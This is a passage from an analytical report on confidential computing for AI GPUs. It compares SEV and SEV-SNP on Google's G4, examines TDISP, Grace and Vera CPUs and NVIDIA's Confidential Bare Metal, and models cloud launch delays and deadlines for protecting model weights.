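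Google has not explained why G4 uses plain SEV instead of SEV-SNP, but one possible reason is that it would have had to add SEV-SNP support for Turin processors. In September 2026, it supported SEV-SNP only on one older series, in 12 zones, with Milan processors that are two generations older than Turin. It had supported plain SEV on Turin since June 2025, when it released its general-purpose C4D machines. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the requirement for AMD hosts as "SEV/SEV-SNP", so NVIDIA may no longer have required SEV-SNP, the stronger form.

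Under plain SEV, the hypervisor can restore old copies of encrypted pages. SEV-SNP is meant to prevent this. If a company's program checks the GPU before each job and stores the result in memory, a malicious host could wait for a failed check and then restore the page from an earlier successful one. The program would then send the company's data to a GPU that had not passed. This attack would be difficult because the host would have to find the right page and restore it at the right moment.

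The CPU's registers may be another weak point, because Google lists the G4's protection only as "AMD SEV". If that excludes SEV-ES, the hypervisor could interrupt the virtual machine and read its registers. These would sometimes contain the GPU driver's encryption keys, because the driver encrypts data on the CPU.

Attestation is weaker too. Andy Qin, the chief executive of Vertebrae, which analyzes sensitive work discussions, said in Google's announcement that the company needed "hardware-signed attestation" for both the CPU and the GPU. A key in the chip signs the GPU's report. But on Google's other machines with plain SEV, a software-based security module that Google manages provides the evidence about the virtual machine. If the G4 works the same way, customers who want proof that their data is protected from Google have to rely on Google for the CPU part of that proof.

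The GPU's evidence would be weaker as a result, because the customer also relies on the CPU's evidence to confirm that the GPU driver is genuine.

Google distinguished the two forms when it released SEV-SNP machines in 2024, describing their purpose as preventing malicious attacks from the hypervisor, SecurityWeek reported. The confidential G4 should still protect a customer against someone who can only read the host's memory, such as a technician who copies it or an intruder with limited access. A customer who does not trust Google at all would be better off with the H100 machine, which uses Intel TDX, but its supply is much less reliable.

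### Apple's private deployment

Google has also combined Blackwell GPUs with TDX for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promises that nobody but the user can see these requests. The service ran only in Apple's own data centers until 2026. In June 2026, Apple announced at its developer conference that the service was expanding to Google Cloud. According to NVIDIA, it runs models that Apple and Google built together using technology from Google's Gemini models.

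Lugani and Narjala list the parts: Intel TDX for the virtual machines, NVIDIA's confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip, and open-source host software that the companies developed together. The open host software is unusual because customers of an ordinary confidential machine cannot inspect the host's code, so they rely on the hardware to keep the host out. Here, outside researchers should be able to read much of that code and look for flaws.

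By June 2026, Google could run Blackwell GPUs with TDX in its data centers for a customer as large as Apple. Three months later, its public list still paired TDX only with the H100, and companies could not order Blackwell with TDX from the console.

Unlike such a company, Apple could specify one fixed design, send its own engineers to help build the host software, and control every program that ran on the machines. A public product has to work with each customer's operating system, driver version and programs, and Google has to support it in every region where it is sold. Neither Lugani and Narjala nor NVIDIA says which Blackwell model the machines use or how many GPUs each has, so it is unclear how much of the work would carry over to a machine for general sale.

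Other early uses of confidential Blackwell GPUs were also outside the ordinary cloud market. By April 2026 Google was previewing its Gemini models on Blackwell GPUs in customers' own data centers, where confidential mode keeps the infrastructure's operators from seeing prompts. NVIDIA describes a partnership in which Dell and SpaceXAI protect model weights on Blackwell servers at business customers' sites. In each case, one supplier could choose the whole configuration in advance.

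### Removing the bounce buffer

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) standard could eventually eliminate the bounce buffer by letting a virtual machine give a trusted device direct access to its private memory. Intel's processor support for TDISP is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

The standard works roughly as follows:

1. A trusted part of the CPU's system (the TDX module on Intel, the security processor on AMD) opens an authenticated session with the GPU and collects its certificates and measurements.
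2. The two sides agree on keys for the PCIe link. Hardware at each end then encrypts the traffic and checks it for tampering.
3. The GPU locks the settings that a malicious host might otherwise change, such as the memory addresses that lead to its functions.
4. The virtual machine compares the GPU's evidence with the expected values and decides whether to accept it.
5. If it does, the CPU allows the GPU to read and write private memory. If anyone later changes the locked settings, the GPU enters an error state and the access ends.

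TDISP could make transfers between the CPU and GPU much faster. A B200 exchanges about 10 GB per second with the CPU in confidential mode, while a full-width connection of the PCIe generation it uses can carry about 63 GB per second in each direction. Loading 80 GB of weights would take about eight seconds at the first speed and a little over one at the second. A service that often swaps models would benefit most. TDISP would not reduce the slowdown from encrypting NVLink traffic, because that traffic does not pass through the CPU.

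Direct access also requires more trust in the GPU. When the driver uses a bounce buffer, a GPU with faulty firmware can read only what the driver sends it. Once a virtual machine has accepted a GPU under TDISP, the same fault might expose the rest of the virtual machine's private memory, so the check in the fourth step matters more.

Blackwell GPUs are ready for the standard, but the first processors with TDX or SEV-SNP lack the necessary circuits, and a cloud provider cannot add those with an update. Direct access also needs new host software, processor firmware, guest operating systems, GPU drivers, and attestation rules that cover the device. Almost the same dependencies delayed the H100. NVIDIA's August 2025 software still used a bounce buffer in every mode, and so did Asad and Grunseid's B200 server in June 2026.

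Google may get there first with its own AI chip, the TPU. On 9 November 2026 it announced a confidential version, the TPU 8tx, with AMD's Turin processors as hosts. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes how AMD's protection checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. This matches SEV-TIO, although the article does not use the name. Google claims almost no loss of performance. It designs both the TPU and the cloud it runs in, so it has fewer companies to coordinate with than with an NVIDIA GPU. But in September its documentation still stated that customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

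### When the CPU is Grace or Vera

TDX works only on Intel processors and SEV-SNP only on AMD processors. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks use Grace, an Arm-based CPU, so a cloud provider cannot protect them the same way as a server with eight B200s.

NVIDIA's Grace CPU does not support the Confidential Compute Architecture, Arm's technology for confidential virtual machines. Its cores use Arm's Neoverse V2 design, which came too early to include it. If NVIDIA allowed it, a cloud could still start an ordinary virtual machine on Grace and attach a GPU in confidential mode, but the hypervisor could read the model's weights in the CPU's memory before they reached the GPU. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes listed only Intel and AMD hosts for confidential mode.

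Grace systems also connect the CPU and GPU differently, over NVLink-C2C, a very fast link that lets each processor use the other's memory directly. This direct access is one of the main attractions of the design, but because of it, the protections NVIDIA built around PCIe and the bounce buffer do not carry over unchanged.

Google's choice of host for the TPU 8tx may reflect the same problem. TechRadar suggests that Google passed over Axion, its own Arm processor, because it had audited its confidential computing software only for Intel and AMD. Axion uses the same Neoverse V2 design as Grace, so the simpler explanation is that Axion lacks the hardware for confidential computing.

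Vera, the CPU that replaces Grace in Rubin racks, is meant to close this gap. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single security domain that covers its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. NVIDIA supplies the CPU, GPU, links and most of the firmware, which should make it easier to have all the parts ready at the same time.

Clouds would still need new software. Much of the Linux code for hosting confidential virtual machines is specific to Intel or AMD, and attestation services would have to be updated to verify evidence from a Vera CPU. Customers would also lose the protection of having a separate company, such as Intel, vouch for the processor, because NVIDIA vouches for both the CPU and the GPU in a Vera Rubin rack.

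### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a product for customers who rent whole machines. It lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by someone else, according to Sina's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA now sells confidential computing in three forms, which differ mainly in who runs the software.

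| Form | What the customer runs | What the provider runs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machines | The operating system and programs inside the virtual machine | The host and its hypervisor |
| Confidential containers | Programs packaged for Kubernetes, each group in its own protected environment | The host, and often Kubernetes itself |
| Confidential Bare Metal | All the main software on the server | The building, power, network and hardware |

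With bare metal, the customer operates and verifies the environment, and the provider stays outside the trust boundary. This suits an AI company that needs more GPUs than it owns but does not want to expose its model weights to each new data center. Such a company usually has the staff to run its own servers, while a hospital renting one GPU probably does not.

It also offers a way around the missing feature in Grace. If the provider runs no hypervisor, the customer's memory does not need to be protected from one. The provider still controls the hardware, including the management controller and the firmware that starts the server, so the customer needs evidence that the firmware is genuine and that neither the provider nor an earlier customer has left anything behind. Sina lists hardware isolation, attestation and access control as protections. NVIDIA's product page does not explain what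 protects the data in Grace's memory from someone in the data center with physical tools, which is a serious omission for a product meant to protect valuable model weights.

According to Sina, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to the HGX and DGX versions of Rubin NVL8, servers with eight Rubin GPUs and Intel or AMD processors. The Vera Rubin NVL72 is not on that list, even though NVIDIA advertises that system's security elsewhere.

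Much of the announcement concerned plans. Google was to offer rack-scale confidential computing on A4X Max, its bare-metal GB300 machine. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026), a Russian report on a related announcement, says Google "will become" one of the first clouds to do so. The AI company Cohere planned to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault, its service for running models privately. Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo were to supply certified servers.

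Sina also names CoreWeave, Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, but gives no machine, GPU or launch date for any of them. For Azure, this might refer only to the H100 machine it had been selling for two years. Google's G4 was the only confidential Blackwell product in these October reports that customers could already rent. ServerNews presented its general availability as news about eleven weeks after Google's release notes recorded it.

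### The first Rubin machines

NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026 and promoted confidential computing as one of its five main innovations, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *NVIDIA Kicks Off the Next Generation of AI With Rubin*. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026) notes that NVIDIA announced the system was in production in January, March and June.

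Google's A5X is a bare-metal Rubin machine built on Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. In October, Google and NVIDIA announced that it would become generally available in November. ServerNews wrote that it would launch in Europe, but according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили про загальну доступність інфраструктури на базі NVIDIA* (2026), a Ukrainian report, Europe would follow later. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, was the first to get access.

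Both reports cover confidential computing at some length for the A4X Max and the G4, but neither mentions it for the A5X. The A5X probably launched without confidential mode, since these reports would have been an obvious place for Google to announce it.

AWS made two kinds of Rubin machine generally available on 1 December. Its P7-VeraRubin UltraServers use the NVL72 racks, and its P7-Rubin machines are meant for models of up to about a trillion parameters. Buck describes their speed and uses at length but does not include NVIDIA's confidential mode among the features he presents. The security work he describes concerns rules for what AI agents may do.

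An AWS customer can therefore rent the rack that NVIDIA advertises as a single security domain, but apparently not with that protection switched on. It is too early to call this a delay on the scale of the H100's, because the machines had been on general sale for only four days by 5 December. NVIDIA had also announced confidential support for the eight-GPU Rubin servers six weeks before AWS's launch, whereas the H100's trial software did not arrive until the same week as AWS's first H100 machines.

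## How long the delays were and what caused them

Azure's customers could first rent a confidential H100 for production work about 23 months after NVIDIA began shipping the chip, and Google's about 33 months after. NVIDIA's software accounted for roughly the first 17 months in both cases. The rest is harder to explain because neither cloud provider has published a breakdown, but comparing the launches rules out some causes and limits how much of the delay others could have caused.

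### The delays from each starting point

NVIDIA's release notes for its supported H100 software are dated February 2024, but NVIDIA's *Version 550.54.15(Linux)/551.78(Windows)* (2024) gives 18 March as the release date of the driver named in those notes. Most customers probably could not have installed the full software before then, so the calculations below use the March date.

| Confidential machine | On general sale | After H100 shipments began | After the ordinary cloud machine | After NVIDIA's supported software |
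|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, one H100 | 24 September 2024 | About 23 months | 190 days (one-GPU machine) or 414 days (eight-GPU machine) | 190 days |
| Google, one H100 | 31 July 2025 | About 33 months | About 22 months | 500 days |
| Google, one RTX PRO 6000 (G4) | 7 August 2026 | – | 291 days | About 12 months |
| Several B200s | Not launched | – | Over 18 months so far | About 11 months so far |
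| GB200 rack | Not launched | – | Over 21 months so far | About 6 weeks so far |
| GB300 rack | Planned at Google | – | Over 7 months so far | About 6 weeks so far |
| Vera Rubin rack | Not launched | – | 65 days so far | Not on NVIDIA's October 2026 list |

"Not launched" means that AWS, Azure and Google have no confidential machine with that hardware on general sale. The open intervals run from the earliest ordinary machine with a known date, on any cloud, to 5 December 2026. For Vera Rubin, that is CoreWeave's machine, which *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported as available on 1 October. For the GB200 and GB300, the last column counts from NVIDIA's announcement of support on 21 October.

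The H100's delay had three stages. For about nine months after the first shipments, NVIDIA had no confidential-computing software for it. NVIDIA released a trial version on 25 July 2023, the date on Nertney's white paper, and the supported driver 237 days later. Azure took 190 days after the driver's release to offer usable machines, and Google took 500.

NVIDIA's software accounts for nearly three-quarters of Azure's delay and about half of Google's, counting from the first shipments. Its share is smaller counting from when customers could first rent an H100 from a large cloud. AWS put its ordinary machine on general sale one day after NVIDIA released the trial. Azure's confidential machine followed 426 days later, and customers were waiting for NVIDIA's supported driver for 236 of those days.

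For Blackwell, NVIDIA's part of the delay shrank, but it isn't clear that the clouds' part did. Software for several B200s has been available for about 11 months, and none of the three large clouds has released a confidential machine that uses them. That delay is already longer than Azure's with the H100, though still shorter than Google's.

Early signs suggest that Rubin could move faster than the H100 did. On 17 November 2026, 47 days after Patrizio's report, Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) announced a "technology preview" of confidential computing on Vera Rubin racks. With the H100, Azure took 100 days from its first ordinary machine to a sign-up preview. The two previews are not equivalent, because the Rubin one is a demonstration that Microsoft describes as work toward future products.

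The demonstration uses one node with four GPUs, a small part of the 72-GPU rack. A program on the node checks signed evidence from the CPU and all four GPUs, and the node then loads a 397-billion-parameter model split across the GPUs. It runs as bare metal, so the customer's own operating system must also be trusted. Microsoft has shown that the main pieces can work together, but a product would also need to work across many nodes and customers.

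### A simple model of the launch date

A cloud cannot launch a confidential machine until every part is ready, so a simple model of the launch date is:

launch date = date when the last dependency was ready + integration time

Integration time here means everything between that date and general availability, including testing, fixing faults and installing enough servers. The table applies the model to the three machines that have launched.

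| Dependency | Azure H100 | Google H100 | Google G4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU protection in production at that cloud | 19 July 2022 | 27 September 2024 | 13 June 2025 |
| Ordinary machine with the same GPU | 18 March 2024 | September 2023 | 20 October 2025 |
| NVIDIA's supported software | 18 March 2024 | 18 March 2024 | August 2025 |
| NVIDIA's GPU attestation | July 2023 | July 2023 | August 2025 |
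| **Last dependency** | **18 March 2024** | **27 September 2024** | **20 October 2025** |
| **Integration time** | **190 days** | **307 days** | **291 days** |

A cloud does not strictly need to launch an ordinary machine before a confidential one, but doing so shows that it has suitable servers working. Azure's ordinary machine and NVIDIA's driver became available on the same day, so an earlier driver alone would not have changed the predicted launch date.

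Intel's TDX was the last dependency to be ready at Google. If Google had supported TDX for production by 18 March 2024, NVIDIA's driver would have been the last instead, and Google could have launched up to 193 days earlier, around 19 January 2025, assuming the same integration time.

Google's delay was much shorter for the G4 than for the H100. In the model, almost all the improvement came from having the dependencies ready by the time the ordinary machine launched, while the integration time fell by only 16 days.

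Integration time is only the part of the delay left over, though, so it doesn't measure the amount of work. Microsoft was preparing customers' operating systems in April 2023 and invited sign-ups for the preview in November, long before the supported driver came out. General availability came 314 days after that invitation. Google gave approved customers access in October 2024, within five weeks of TDX's general release, so it must have done much of the engineering while TDX was still in preview.

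Outsiders also cannot see some dependencies, such as Azure's move to the newer Genoa processors and Google's work on a one-GPU version of its eight-GPU machine. If either job finished later than the dates in the table, the real integration time was shorter. Launch dates can also depend on marketing. Microsoft, for example, announced both its H100 preview and its Rubin demonstration at its Ignite conference.

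### Which explanations fit

NVIDIA's engineers asked for the H100's confidential circuits late in the chip's development. The first chips still had them, so any delay caused by the late request must have come through the software. The software required a lot of work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) lists changes to CUDA's runtime, to NVIDIA's drivers inside and outside the operating system's kernel, and to the system that moves memory between CPU and GPU.

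According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, participants at an October 2025 workshop heard that NVIDIA had begun researching confidential GPU computing six years earlier because one customer asked for it. The late request may have contributed to the 17-month wait for the supported driver, but this is an inference. The request cannot explain the time Azure and Google took afterward.

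Missing CPU support is the best-documented cause at Google, where it accounts for up to 193 days of the delay. Azure had already been selling SEV-SNP machines for 20 months when NVIDIA released the driver, so missing CPU support explains much less of its delay, unless the move to AMD's Genoa CPUs held Azure up.

The slow work on mainline Linux is a poor explanation for the delay before either launch, because Azure uses its own hypervisor and Google made TDX generally available 244 days before Linus Torvalds merged the code for hosting it.

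#### Scarce chips

H100s were in short supply in 2023, and cloud providers could rent them out without confidential mode. They had little reason to set some aside for a product that was slower, harder to test and limited to one GPU per virtual machine. This explanation is also an inference, since no provider has given it as a reason.

Google's rental terms are much stricter for the confidential H100 than for the confidential G4, which gives the scarcity explanation some support. But if scarcity were the main cause of the delay, the more widely available G4 should have taken much less time to integrate than the H100. Scarcity seems to be a better explanation for how few confidential H100s Google offers than for when they arrived.

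#### Demand

Weak demand is harder to test as a cause because the available evidence comes mostly from companies that sell the technology. VentureBeat reported on a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. The survey found that 75% of organizations were adopting confidential computing, but 18% were using it in production and 57% were running pilots, which may never become paying workloads.

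The survey was also about confidential computing in general, so it cannot show how many customers wanted a confidential GPU. Its less flattering results may be more useful, because a promoter has less reason to exaggerate them. Of the respondents, 84% reported problems validating attestation and 75% reported a shortage of skills. This suggests that some customers were interested but could not easily use what was already on sale.

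According to elsiejang1, a Google representative at the October 2025 workshop confirmed that Google's own AI chip, the TPU, did not yet support confidential computing and said more demand might put it on the roadmap. Google announced a confidential TPU 13 months later. The remark is second-hand and concerns the TPU rather than GPUs, but it shows that at least one large cloud provider considered demand when deciding whether to build or postpone this kind of product.

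NVIDIA released the software for confidential eight-GPU machines in early 2025. Alibaba Cloud offers one, but AWS, Azure and Google do not. This is evidence against the explanation that customers wanted confidential GPUs but not machines with only one, because the clouds should then have launched eight-GPU machines soon after the release. Hopper's unencrypted NVLink may have put customers off, but that cannot explain why the three clouds have not launched a confidential machine with several B200s either.

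Large buyers have made their own arrangements. Google runs confidential Blackwell GPUs for Apple, and *Apple Quietly Surrenders To A Compromise On The New Siri* (Saleem, 2026) identifies them as B200s. If that report is right, Google could operate the B200 in confidential mode by mid-2026 but had not offered it as a public product.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, instead sells a finished service, and promises business customers that neither it nor the cloud provider can see their data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). The service's existence shows that Cohere expects to find buyers, but not how many it has. If customers mostly buy confidential computing as part of such services, cloud providers may see little demand for machines that customers have to set up themselves.

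#### Validation

The companies' few direct statements suggest that the delays came from the time needed for testing. NVIDIA's engineers wanted "security soak time" before a full release, and Microsoft cautioned during its preview that new hardware takes time to mature.

The dates in Google Cloud's release notes give a rough measure of how long such testing takes. When Google moved its existing SEV protection to Milan processors in 2022, the preview lasted 27 days. The previews for its first SEV, SEV-SNP and TDX machines lasted 140, 151 and 183 days. Google's confidential H100 machine, which combined a recent CPU feature with a GPU, spent nine to ten months in preview, counting from the October 2024 preview for approved customers. Azure's took just over ten months, counting from the invitation to sign up.

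One would expect this pattern if unfamiliar combinations need longer tests, so validation is the most likely explanation for most of the time that Azure and Google took once they had every part. The durations don't prove this, because a preview can also last longer when a provider has too few servers or gives the product low priority.

Validation explains the G4's delay much less well. Google's listed preview lasted 52 days, but it began 239 days after the ordinary G4 launched, when NVIDIA's software and Google's SEV support were both ready. Google may have been testing privately, working on Apple's system or waiting for customers to ask. For Blackwell, the providers' priorities therefore seem to have mattered more than missing technology, though neither Google nor Microsoft has confirmed this.

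### Planning for a deadline

Suppose an AI developer wants to protect the weights of a 397-billion-parameter model from 1 January 2028. It first has to decide how much protection it needs. RAND, a research organization, recommended security level 4 or 5 for frontier models in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Those levels are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading hacking organizations to the most capable states. According to elsiejang1's summary, RAND sets three requirements for confidential computing at level 4:

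- The protected environment must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside that environment and stored only there.
- Only approved, audited and signed code may run, and it may output nothing except the model's answers.

Turning on confidential mode is not enough for a machine to meet all of these requirements. RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs lacked the physical protection. A key broker outside the virtual machine usually holds the key, which also conflicts with the second requirement as summarized. The developer can fix the key handling and the code, but protection against physical attacks depends on the hardware and the building.

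The model is too large for one GPU, and the H100's unencrypted NVLink is a poor fit for the first requirement, so the developer needs a server with several Blackwell or newer GPUs and encrypted links. The developer also needs time to write its attestation rules, lock down its software and rehearse updates. The three months allowed for this work is an assumption, but a shorter period would be risky for a team doing it for the first time.

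The next table works backward from the deadline, using the shortest and longest integration times measured so far.

| Step | At Azure's pace (190 days) | At Google's H100 pace (307 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights protected | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Cloud machine on general sale | 1 October 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Last dependency ready | 25 March 2027 | 28 November 2026 |
| Ordinary machine on sale, if NVIDIA's software takes 236 days as it did for the H100 | 1 August 2026 | 6 April 2026 |

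The B200's hardware and software were both ready by January 2026, which appears early enough to meet these dates easily. At the same two paces, a confidential B200 machine should have launched between mid-July and mid-November 2026, but none did. The measured intervals come only from machines that eventually launched, so they underestimate the wait for a machine that a cloud may never offer.

The outcome is less clear for servers with eight Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA announced confidential support for them in October 2026, and AWS began renting out its ordinary Rubin machines on 1 December. If NVIDIA's software is ready for production, confidential machines would arrive almost four months before the deadline at Azure's pace, counting from the last dependency, and three days after it at Google's. However, AWS relies on Nitro, so another cloud would have to offer the confidential version. Vera Rubin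 racks went on sale too late to meet either date in the last row, unless NVIDIA delivers supported software faster than it did for the H100.

If the developer buys dedicated servers, it doesn't have to wait for a cloud provider to launch a product. NVIDIA already supports several B200s in one confidential virtual machine, and its 2026 requirements for confidential containers list a standard Ubuntu kernel. If the developer allows six months for delivery, three to set up and test the host, and three for its own preparations, it would have to order by 1 January 2027. These allowances are assumptions. Azure took 190 days to prepare a public product, so three months for the host seems reasonable for a team with one type of server and one customer.

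The developer would have to pay for whole servers and maintain the hypervisor, firmware and attestation rules itself. But it could choose the building and control who touches the hardware, which would help against the physical attacks that the chips do not stop. It would still need confidential mode to protect the weights from its own administrators, who would now operate the machines, and from intruders using their accounts.

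Renting dedicated servers that a provider has already configured would avoid the delivery time. With the same two allowances of three months each, the developer could start as late as 1 July 2027. The developer would first have to confirm that the provider offers several B200s with encrypted NVLink, and would have less control over physical access than in its own building.

The choice also depends on when the developer will know whether a suitable cloud machine is coming. Google's listed H100 preview lasted 97 days, so at that pace a public preview would have to open by 26 June 2027. That is just before the last date to start renting configured servers, so a developer willing to use someone else's building can wait until late June for a preview. The last safe date to order servers is almost six months earlier, so a developer that insists on using its own building has to decide by the new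 year.
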